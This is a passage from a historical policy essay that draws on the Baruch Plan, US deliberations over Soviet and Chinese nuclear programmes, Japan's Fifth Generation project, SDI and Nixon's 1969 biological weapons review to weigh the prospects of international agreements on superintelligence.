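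The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own every uranium mine and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still operate power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" so that nobody could easily make a weapon from it. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would hold all of them if the system collapsed.

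President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American case. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote it. On June 14, 1946, he told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
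|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The authority owns and runs them all | The authority runs only the dangerous ones; private firms mine and refine | No international ownership |
| First step | Countries disclose their facilities in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end | Handed over at the end | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
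| Punishment | Relies on openness and early warning | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Left open | No veto on atomic matters | Veto applies |

The Baruch Plan and Gromyko's plan both ran into the commitment problem, because each government wanted the other to go first. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and its laboratories while the United States went on making bombs. Washington could then abandon the plan, having learned what it wanted to know. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that Moscow had only two cards, the state of its research and the size of its uranium reserves, and that the plan required it to show both at once. Soviet leaders worried more that a list of their atomic sites would give American bombers a list of targets. Gromyko's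 plan reversed the risk by having the United States disarm before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which hardly mattered. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a UN vote would not settle that. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, on which Baruch's plan was based, also had a technical flaw, because denaturing fissile material does not work as described there.

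At the end of December 1946 the commission backed the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto them, so the abstentions amounted to a rejection.

*The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls the plan an early and serious attempt at control. Zaidi and Dafoe are more sceptical, and think that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. American officers wanted atomic bombs to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, and Stalin had committed to building his own. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that more skilful diplomacy would not have saved the plan, and that success would have required very different circumstances,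 such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength.

It is still remarkable that a government with a monopoly on atomic weapons formally offered to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to the recent war and to public horror at the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. People who want a similar agreement on superintelligence would have to win support for it without a comparable disaster as evidence of the danger.

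### Calls for preventive war

Some Americans thought the United States should attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force. George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed in a 1949 book that Washington give Moscow a choice between accepting the Baruch Plan and losing its atomic plants. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had pacifist sympathies, wanted the United States to threaten war. One listener remembered Russell arguing that the two powers were bound to fight eventually, and that a war after both had the bomb would be far worse.

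The idea of striking first also reached President Truman. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a 1947 report by the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini. The board argued that attack would be the only generally effective defence against atomic weapons, and that the United States must be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, bracketed these paragraphs so that Truman would consider them carefully. They told him that the decision was political and therefore his.

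Truman never adopted preventive war as policy. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". When General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, the Air Force removed him from his post. Truman later wrote that war doesn't prevent anything "except peace". Gentile warns that this account makes the policy of the late 1940s sound more settled than it was, because military planners were thinking much more about how to win a war than about how to deter one.

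Besides objections of principle, an attack to stop the Soviet bomb faced practical obstacles. In January 1946 one group of planners assumed that the Air Force had 196 atomic bombs. The whole country had about seven then, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Nobody knew enough about the Soviet programme to choose targets with confidence. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe and held it for at least a year. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but might make the population more determined to fight.

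American leaders also thought they had plenty of time. The government was secretly trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union could not make do with its poorer ores. Many officials were so confident of the American lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that good intelligence about Soviet progress might have made a strike more likely. If they are right, rivals do not always become calmer as they learn more about each other's projects.

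The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised Washington. On January 31, 1950, Truman responded by ordering work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb and a review of national strategy. The review, *NSC 68* (1950), rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union because many Americans would find it repugnant and because atomic bombing alone would probably not make Moscow surrender. It recommended a large military build-up instead. The idea of an ultimatum returned in 1953, when a committee under the retired general James Doolittle proposed giving the Soviet Union two years to reach a nuclear settlement or face attack. President Eisenhower quickly turned it down, according to Gilbert's *Preempt or Prevent*.

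### Kennedy's approach to Moscow

Mao Zedong decided to build a Chinese bomb in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. The Soviet Union helped at first but began withdrawing its help in 1959. When John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, American intelligence knew that the programme existed but little else.

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified papers to trace what US officials considered doing about a Chinese bomb. One of Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Kennedy feared it would weaken the American position in Asia, and CIA analysts feared other countries would want bombs too. In September 1961 a State Department planner, George McGhee, suggested helping India to test a bomb before China did. Secretary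 of State Dean Rusk refused to start down "a jungle path from which I see no exit".

Kennedy's interest grew sharply in 1963. In January he told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the test-ban talks with Moscow was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. In April the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon a list of ways to force China to sign a test ban, including sabotage, a naval blockade, an invasion by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, air strikes on nuclear plants and a tactical nuclear weapon against a selected target. Even LeMay, who had once favoured attacking the Soviet Union, called the open use of force unrealistic in his covering memorandum. China might retaliate, and a promise made under duress might not last. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether China backed down quickly or the conflict widened.

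The administration therefore asked its main enemy, the Soviet Union, for help. In May, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, raised the subject over lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin instead complained about the multilateral force, an American plan for a NATO missile fleet that would give West Germany a say in nuclear decisions. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the fleet in exchange for Soviet help, but Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

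In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the test ban. He told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said that having the bomb would make China more restrained, since countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. He was also in the middle of a bitter ideological quarrel with Beijing, and Burr and Richelson think he could not have risked being seen plotting with Washington against another communist state.

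Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant military action, and Bundy later dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But planning continued after Khrushchev's refusal. On July 31 the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs how a conventional attack could do the most damage to the Chinese programme. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly so far inland without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961. The CIA director still agreed to study the idea with Taiwan.

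### Why the United States let China test

In late 1963, Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, became the first civilian official to examine in detail whether an attack on China's nuclear program would work and whether it was necessary. In October he argued that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia. China's leaders would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless they were already under serious attack, he reasoned, because American forces could strike China while China could not strike the United States. He expected them to use the bomb for prestige and political pressure, which Washington could offset by reassuring its allies.

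In April 1964 he considered four ways to attack China's nuclear programme. An American air raid would need a great many flights. Taiwan's air force would need American help to carry out a raid, and Washington would be unable to hide that help. The United States had no suitable agents inside China to carry out sabotage. A parachuted team of about 100 Taiwanese saboteurs could do great damage to a plant, but several teams would have to attack different plants at almost the same time.

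Johnson thought a successful attack would have real benefits, chiefly that India and Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs. But he expected it to gain only four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. In the earlier numerical example of a laggard's choice, a successful attack stopped the rival for good. If an attack only delays the rival, a government has even less reason to accept the risk.

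He also warned that the United States might not have found all the targets, and he was right. American analysts assumed that China would make its first bomb from plutonium, and they mistook part of the complex at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China was enriching uranium at Lanzhou, in a plant that Johnson himself believed was unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish. The plant had made weapons-grade uranium by January 1964. A raid on Baotou, the site that Kennedy had discussed with Chiang, would have left the source of China's bomb material intact.

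In August 1964 the CIA predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, but China tested one on October 16. By then President Lyndon Johnson was running for election and wanted no confrontation, and Moscow was still unwilling to help. Bundy was still drawn to using force, but the president in effect chose to live with the Chinese bomb and look for trade controls that might slow the programme.

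It is hard to say how much Robert Johnson's work influenced this. Rusk liked it and sent the president a summary, but Burr and Richelson found no evidence that the president read the full study of an attack. They also think Kennedy probably never saw the earlier study. The change of president and the election may have mattered as much as the analysis.

### The Soviet threats of 1969

Five years later the roles were reversed. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, on their disputed border, and more clashes followed that summer. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 but still had few ways to deliver one. On August 18, over lunch in Washington, a Soviet embassy official named Boris Davydov asked a State Department specialist what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Bundy had raised the subject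 with Dobrynin in much the same way in 1963.

President Nixon had told his National Security Council a few days earlier that letting the Soviet Union crush China would be against American interests. On September 5 Elliot Richardson, the State Department's second-ranking official, said in a speech that the United States would not exploit the quarrel but would be deeply concerned if it became a major war. Some of the department's Soviet specialists had taken a similar view in 1963, arguing that a small Chinese nuclear arsenal might help deter Moscow without threatening the United States.

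The Soviet Union did not attack. On September 11 the Soviet and Chinese premiers, Alexei Kosygin and Zhou Enlai, met at Beijing airport. A few days later Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB, hinted in a London newspaper at a strike on China's nuclear test site. China's leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave the capital in October and put the army on alert, but they also agreed to border talks, which began on October 20.

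Nobody outside the Soviet leadership could be sure whether the threat was real. Whatever Moscow intended, the threat brought China to the negotiating table but did not stop its nuclear programme. It also gave Beijing a strong reason to seek better relations with Washington, and Nixon visited China in February 1972. A threat against a great power's weapons programme can therefore harm the state that makes it, even if nobody carries it out, because the target may turn to that state's other enemies.

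### Treaties that restrained other countries

Harriman made no progress on China in 1963, but he did secure the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on August 5. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three countries had already carried out hundreds of tests and could continue underground, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. A newcomer would give up more by signing, because a first test is easier in the open air. China and France refused to join, and China conducted its first test in the atmosphere 14 months later.

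Washington and Moscow also wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. Their talks stalled for years over the US plan for a multilateral force, because the Soviet Union feared a nuclear-armed West Germany at least as much as the United States feared a nuclear-armed China. The United States eventually dropped the plan, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on July 1, 1968.

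The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only those countries that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help other countries make them. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear facilities. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, and the combined American and Soviet stockpile did not peak until 1986.

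The cut-off date meant that the treaty accepted the Chinese bomb. In 1964, Robert Johnson had thought that world opinion might more readily accept an attack on a country that defied an arms control agreement, but he expected China to test a weapon before the superpowers could negotiate such an agreement.

Two enemies could thus cooperate on a dangerous technology when the agreement protected their shared lead and required little of either. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) wants the United States and China to similarly use their joint dominance in AI to prevent the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The experience of the 1960s makes such a bargain look more achievable than a halt. But it would do little to prevent loss of control over AI if both countries were free to keep developing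 it. Ferguson also wants them to slow their own race, a step the superpowers put off in 1968.

### Attacking weak states and strong ones

Governments have been more willing to attack nuclear programmes in weaker countries. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and in 2026 they fought a wider war in which they killed Iran's supreme leader. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. The attackers did not always get what they wanted. After Osirak, Iraq began a larger and more secret programme. Iran responded in 2026 by closing the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones, and Ferguson judged that June that American forces could not reopen it without unacceptable losses.

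The Soviet Union in 1948 and China in 1963 had no nuclear weapons, but both were strong enough to make an attack dangerous. Their size made it hard to find and destroy every important site, and each could retaliate against somewhere nearby that the United States valued, such as Western Europe or Taiwan. The United States and China can now retaliate against each other's cities with nuclear weapons, so an open strike by either on the other's data centres would be more dangerous than anything Truman or Kennedy considered. This supports the doubts about MAIM raised by Mazarr and by Wildeford and Delaney.

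These cases are weaker evidence against covert sabotage. Robert Johnson thought a secret operation was the most politically feasible way to attack China's programme, if the United States could plausibly deny involvement. In 1964 this meant dropping 100 men deep inside China, but a government can now attempt a cyberattack without sending anyone.

A state that cannot safely attack a rival's projects may instead try to control the supplies those projects need. The United States tried this with uranium in the 1940s and failed, because the Soviet Union found enough at home and in Eastern Europe. Advanced chips are much harder to replace. Ferguson fears that China might assert control over Taiwan's trade, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties, and so gain power over TSMC without bombing anything in America. With its chip rule of November 2026, the United States seeks the same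 kind of advantage by legal means.

The most important difference from superintelligence is that American leaders could tolerate the rival bombs they failed to prevent. Truman's officials expected to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and Johnson's calm view of the Chinese bomb depended on overwhelming American nuclear superiority. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to leave it permanently defenceless would have no such reassurance.

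## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the Strategic Defense Initiative: responses to unproven technology

When Kennedy's advisers argued about the Chinese bomb, they all knew that atomic bombs worked. Nobody is that certain about superintelligence, so two episodes from the 1980s offer a closer comparison. In 1981 the Japanese government announced that it would develop computers that could reason, and in March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would destroy nuclear missiles in flight. Experts disputed both ideas, and other governments had to respond before they knew that neither project would achieve its original aim.

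### Computers that reason

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign observers to Tokyo to hear about its Fifth Generation computer project. The new machines were meant to understand speech and draw conclusions from stored knowledge. They would divide the work among many processors and use logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher 1987) puts the planned cost at about £700 million over ten years.

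The project ended up much smaller. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a total of ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) and a staff of about 100 young engineers. They built working machines for logic programming, but nothing that could reason like a person. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the project was "fizzling to a close" (article reproduced by San José State University). The project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, complained that critics had once called it reckless and now blamed it for missing "such grand goals".

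Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the Fifth Generation project was basic research to benefit the whole world and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. Shapiro (1992), who evaluated the project as it was ending, recalled that it also aimed to show that Japan could contribute original ideas instead of exploiting foreign ones.

Few people abroad believed in 1981 that Japan's project was meant to help mankind. According to Keliher, foreign experts saw an attempt to take over the computer industry and suspected that the stated aim was meant to distract them from unfair trade practices. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within about a decade. That success made Japan's promise of a reasoning machine credible, although it was poor evidence that anyone could build one.

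### The American response

Within two and a half years, the United States, Britain and the European Community had all approved large computing programmes. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) and Keliher trace the origins of most of the plans. The table's figure for the cost of the European programme comes from *Commonplaces*, an article from the period.

| Response | Origin of the plan | Start or approval | Money |
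|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing (US government) | Proposal in autumn 1981 | December 1983 | $1 billion over ten years |
| MCC (US companies) | Industry meeting in early 1982 | Opened September 1983 | $300 million over eight years |
| Alvey (Britain) | Dispute over research cuts in September 1981 | April 1983 | £350 million over five years, £200 million of it public |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | Commission initiative in 1979 | February 1984 | £900 million over five years, half of it public |

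Strategic Computing was a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that chips, computer design and artificial intelligence were all ready for rapid progress. By coincidence, he suggested a large programme just as the Japanese were announcing theirs. When he put the idea in writing in September 1982, he justified the cost by the need to compete with Japan.

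Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, did not think the Fifth Generation was a major threat. He and Kahn went to Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper still used the Japanese threat to win over Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for this argument.

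Many in Congress were alarmed, partly because of a book in which the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take the lead in artificial intelligence. When Cooper asked for $50 million for the first year, a senior congressional aide told him to spend substantially more. DARPA offered the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, a computerised assistant for pilots and software for managing battles. DARPA's official plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), presents the programme as an answer to critical problems in defence.

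Roland and Shiman decline to guess whether the programme would have existed without Japan. Kahn would probably have asked for the money anyway, and Reagan was already increasing military spending. Fear of Japan probably mattered most in Congress, where it made a large sum easy to approve. Garvey (2020), in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race*, says the Japanese announcement set off a global arms race that lasted more than a decade. That claim fits the views of Congress better than those of DARPA's managers.

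Some American computer scientists were afraid of the technology itself. One group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, warned that Strategic Computing would lead to machines that decided for themselves whom to kill. They also worried that missile defence might have to act before a president had time to decide. But Roland and Shiman report that their campaign made the programme more credible at the Pentagon, where officers found the weapons the critics described appealing.

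Strategic Computing never produced a thinking machine. Its greatest disappointments were computer vision and expert systems (programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment), and DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle. Work on speech recognition met or exceeded its targets, and the Navy got two useful planning systems. By the end, the programme had become an effort to build faster computers, many with large numbers of processors working in parallel.

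Fear of Japan helped lead to the creation of the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Michael Dertouzos, who directed a computing laboratory at MIT, wrote to the presidents of computer companies to warn them about the Fifth Generation. Partly as a result, the chairman of Control Data brought 18 industry leaders together in Florida to plan joint research. Companies that paid for an MCC project got exclusive use of the resulting patents for three years. IBM and AT&T stayed out, apparently because they feared antitrust prosecution. Congress reduced that risk for research partnerships in 1984.

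The American lead over Japan in artificial intelligence and software grew over the next decade. Roland and Shiman give some credit to both programmes, as well as to chip manufacturers, Microsoft and the entertainment industry. If Cooper was right about Japan's technical choices, the United States might have kept its lead without either programme.

### Alvey and ESPRIT

In September 1981, a month before the Tokyo conference, a board of Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council planned to cut spending on microelectronics by a quarter over five years. Two of the people affected, Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC and David Thomas of the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, decided the best defence was to propose a national programme so large that funding would have to rise. The news from Tokyo then gave them a justification for such a programme.

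In January 1982 Clarke chaired a four-day workshop attended by all six members of the British team that had gone to Japan. Participants drafted a £250 million plan with artificial intelligence as its single focus, yet £110 million of the budget was for chips and chip design and only £60 million for artificial intelligence. When a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom turned the plan into a formal proposal, the industrialist responsible for the section on chips took most of that section from a draft of ESPRIT.

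Margaret Thatcher's government had come to power promising to interfere less in industry, but it approved the programme. The committee had recommended that the government pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects, and the government offered 50% (Hansard, 1983). By the end of 1986 the programme's directors had committed £150 million to 198 projects at 115 companies. Keliher, who wrote before the programme ended, concluded that large defence and telecommunications firms had steered it towards their own short-term interests and become more dependent on the government.

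Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, conceived ESPRIT two years before the Tokyo conference, so fear of the Fifth Generation cannot have caused it. He worried more generally that European companies were losing ground to American and Japanese ones, and invited 12 of the largest in Europe to design a joint programme. Japan's project may still have influenced how officials described ESPRIT. CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988* lists among the programme's aims a move from processing data to processing knowledge, as the key to the next generation of computers.

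The Council of the European Communities (1988) renewed ESPRIT after its first phase, which is better evidence of political support than of technical success. Treleaven argues in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that Japan's main influence abroad was on how governments organised research. European companies and universities had little contact before the Tokyo conference. But Treleaven was writing for the institute that ran the Japanese project, and ESPRIT's early start suggests that closer cooperation was coming anyway.

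### A shield against missiles

Reagan's proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on weapons, some of them based in space, that could shoot down Soviet missiles. It began with about $2 billion. According to Roland and Shiman, $1.6 billion of this was existing research under a new name, and the government added $400 million to reach a total that matched the president's rhetoric. Cooper and his superior, Richard DeLauer, privately opposed the programme. Cooper did not expect the technology to succeed in his lifetime.

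Even an imperfect missile shield could frighten Moscow, because it might stop most of the warheads that survived an American first strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shield could stop 900 warheads. If the Soviet Union fired 5,000, 4,100 would get through. But if the United States struck first and left the Soviet Union with only 1,000, just 100 would get through. Soviet leaders accused Washington of trying to take away their ability to answer a first strike. American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences.

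Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs what the Soviet government did next from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. The government protested at once, but neither its politicians nor its generals yet understood how large the American programme would be. In August 1983 it continued earlier policies by proposing a treaty banning weapons in space and halting tests of its own anti-satellite weapons.

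The Soviet government also asked experts whether the technology would work. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototype laser or particle-beam weapons before about 2000. Soviet engineers had already spent much of the 1970s developing a laser to destroy warheads, and had given up in 1978.

### Copying the shield, then defeating it

The Soviet defence industry wanted its own version of SDI, whatever Velikhov thought. In July 1985 the government approved two enormous research programmes, one for ground-based missile defences and the other for weapons in space. They were meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a shield, but the government did not promise to build one. Most of the projects already existed. The space weapons programme even included the Mir space station and the Soviet space shuttle, probably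 because their builders hoped that a link to SDI would protect their budgets. Like Kahn and Clarke, they used a foreign threat to pay for work they already wanted to do.

The Soviet effort to copy the Strategic Defense Initiative did not last. One of the main projects was Skif, a space-based laser that Soviet engineers had been developing since 1976. They rushed to launch a mock-up, but by early 1987 political leaders feared that anything resembling a weapons test would damage arms control talks. Officials cancelled most of the experiments on board, and the Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. A software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit, and work on Skif stopped within months.

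Soviet planners turned instead to ways of defeating an American shield. The best time to destroy a missile is during the first few minutes of flight, when its engines are burning and it still carries all its warheads. New engines could shorten this period. Engineers could also cover a missile with heat-absorbing material, or make it spin so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. They studied fitting the largest missile with eight separate second stages, which would give the shield eight targets early in the flight. Decoys and manoeuvring warheads would make interception harder later on. Other weapons would attack the American satellites.

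These measures mostly used proven technology. By Soviet estimates, one package of anti-satellite projects cost about 5% as much as the programme for ground-based defences and less than 1% as much as the space programme. The second comparison makes the package look especially cheap because the space programme's budget included a shuttle and a space station, but the first still shows that attacking a missile defence was much cheaper than building one. The Soviet government approved the countermeasures in August 1987, but kept most of the ones for its missiles as plans, to use only if arms control failed or the United States abandoned the treaty limiting missile defences.

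### Reykjavik

In October 1986 Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik, Iceland. Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would limit SDI, particularly its tests in space. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew the offer. Two days later the Politburo told the military to speed up work on countermeasures.

In December 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, although Reagan had made no concessions on missile defence. Podvig argues that Soviet leaders could agree to this because they now knew how to defeat a missile shield. The order of events is consistent with this explanation, but also with others. Gorbachev badly wanted to reduce the military burden on the economy, and funding and technical difficulties were already likely to shrink the American plans.

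Supporters of SDI, by contrast, argue that it confronted the Soviet Union with a technological race it could not afford, forcing it to make concessions and eventually accept defeat. Podvig cites Peter Schweizer's 1994 book *Victory* as an example of this view. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, also believes it played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

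Podvig's evidence counts heavily against the strong version of this claim. The Soviet Union returned to arms talks in the winter of 1984–85 without changing its main positions, before its planners had seriously considered SDI's effects. Few of the projects it approved in response were new, and most never got beyond plans on paper. Officials argued little about moving money from the military to civilian uses until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions about SDI. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* notes that older accounts relied almost entirely on American sources, so they had little evidence of this kind.

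Soviet leaders worried enough about SDI to make it a central issue at two summits. Podvig finds that Gorbachev wanted limits on it partly because he could not otherwise restrain his own defence industry, so the programme did put pressure on him, though indirectly. Podvig also warns that figures for Soviet military spending are very unreliable, and judges the burden mainly by what engineers built and tested.

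Moscow kept investing in missiles after the United States launched SDI, though some of the programme's American supporters had hoped it would persuade Moscow to stop. Soviet engineers began work on a gliding warhead that could evade defences and tested it in 1990. Russia tested it again in 2004, in response to a later American missile-defence system.

### If superintelligence stays in dispute

The first responses to the two programs were similar. Strategic Computing became law 26 months after the Tokyo conference, and the Soviet government approved its own version of SDI 28 months after Reagan's speech. In both cases, researchers and companies got money for existing plans by pointing to a foreign rival. The Soviet Union later looked for a cheap way to defeat SDI, whereas Western governments paid to match Japan.

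The responses later differed according to what the research would be worth if the original promise was false. Better chips and speech recognition were useful even if no computer ever learned to reason, and Strategic Computing cost only about $100 million a year. A laser that could not shoot down missiles was worth very little, so Soviet leaders had good reason to drop their copy of the Strategic Defense Initiative once they had a cheaper way to counter it.

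Advanced AI is more like computing in this respect. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible can still pay for AI research because it expects better weapons, medicines or software, so disagreement among experts is unlikely to keep governments out of the field. These other motives also make it harder to infer what a government believes from what it funds. Spending is usually better evidence of belief than speeches, but Cooper launched a billion-dollar programme while thinking that the threat he described to Congress was exaggerated. *How America outcompeted Japan* (Frey, 2025) compares Washington's present anxiety about China with its fear of Japan in the 1980s. An agency or company can use the new fear in the same way.

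SDI is the better guide to what a state might do if it thought a rival's superintelligence could be decisive but doubted that it would work. The state would consult its scientists, look for cheap protection and try to bargain. Each of these would be harder with superintelligence. Soviet engineers could design countermeasures because they knew what a shield had to do and roughly how it would work. Nobody can list the weapons a superintelligence might invent, or be sure whether any could defeat nuclear deterrents. By Velikhov's estimate, Moscow also had at least 15 years to prepare. Some forecasters in late 2026 expect AI to surpass the best human researchers within about a year, so a government that waits for its experts to agree may have almost no time left.

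The bargaining over SDI is discouraging too. Reagan would not trade away a technology that senior Pentagon officials thought would fail, and a leader who hopes to build superintelligence may be just as reluctant. Washington and Moscow reached agreement once Moscow no longer needed the United States to stop SDI. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model of an AI race, a moratorium becomes easier when losing the race is more bearable. But the Soviet Union had to protect itself only against an American system that worked as intended. Countermeasures against a rival would do little to protect a state whose own AI had escaped its control.

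## Biological weapons, 1969–1992: a weapon dangerous to its owner

Biological weapons, unlike the Fifth Generation or missile defence, were likely to harm the country that built them, because nobody who releases a disease can be certain where it will stop. That makes them the closest precedent for a technology that may escape its makers' control. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons without asking any other country to do the same. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

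### The review of 1969

By 1969 the United States had been developing biological weapons for about 25 years and had stockpiles of them. Officials in Washington knew the technology was credible, but they questioned whether it was useful. In April Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for an immediate review of both chemical and biological weapons. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 an Army nerve-gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep.

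Pressure grew while officials worked on the review. Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons, and the Soviet Union proposed one against both chemical and biological weapons. Charles Yost, the American representative at the United Nations, warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty without a settled policy, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

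In October, National Security Council staff summarised the findings in ten pages. They described biological weapons as cheap and extremely potent, but relatively unreliable and uncontrollable. They saw "no clearly defined military utility" in the lethal ones for three reasons. Nobody could confidently predict the weapons' effects or confine them to a target, they would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war, and they worked too slowly to be an effective response to a biological attack. Non-lethal agents seemed useful only against a weak enemy that could neither protect itself nor escalate.

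The staff judged chemical weapons quite differently:

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | Slow and hard to confine | Fast and suited to a battlefield |
| Threat from abroad | "Unclear, undefined and undetectable" | Soviet forces in Europe better equipped than American ones |
| Retaliation in kind | Too slow, with probably no military result | Would force the attacker to fight in protective clothing too |
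| Advice of the Defense Secretary's office | Defensive research only | Keep enough to retaliate |

Nixon largely followed this advice. He gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones for retaliation, promising not to use them first. If moral revulsion had decided the matter, he would probably have given up both. Chemical weapons were also easier to control, so we can't fully separate the role of usefulness from that of control in his decision. But the staff treated poor control mainly as a military defect, and they did not mention a global epidemic in their summary.

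Nixon emphasised that danger much more in public. On November 25 he warned of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics and harm to future generations. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the American programme, calls this rationale demonstrably false and points to extensive field trials. Most of the agents in the American arsenal also did not spread easily between people, which made a worldwide epidemic unlikely. But trials could not reproduce the conditions of a war, and nobody could promise that future research would keep to the less contagious diseases.

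It is less clear how much officials worried about weaker states. The National Security Council staff noted that virtually any industrial country could make biological weapons, but did not develop the point. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who was urging the White House to give the weapons up, went further and argued that a country with nuclear weapons had nothing to gain by pioneering a cheap substitute that poorer countries could copy. Renouncing the weapons gave Washington a chance to discourage their spread with almost no loss of military strength.

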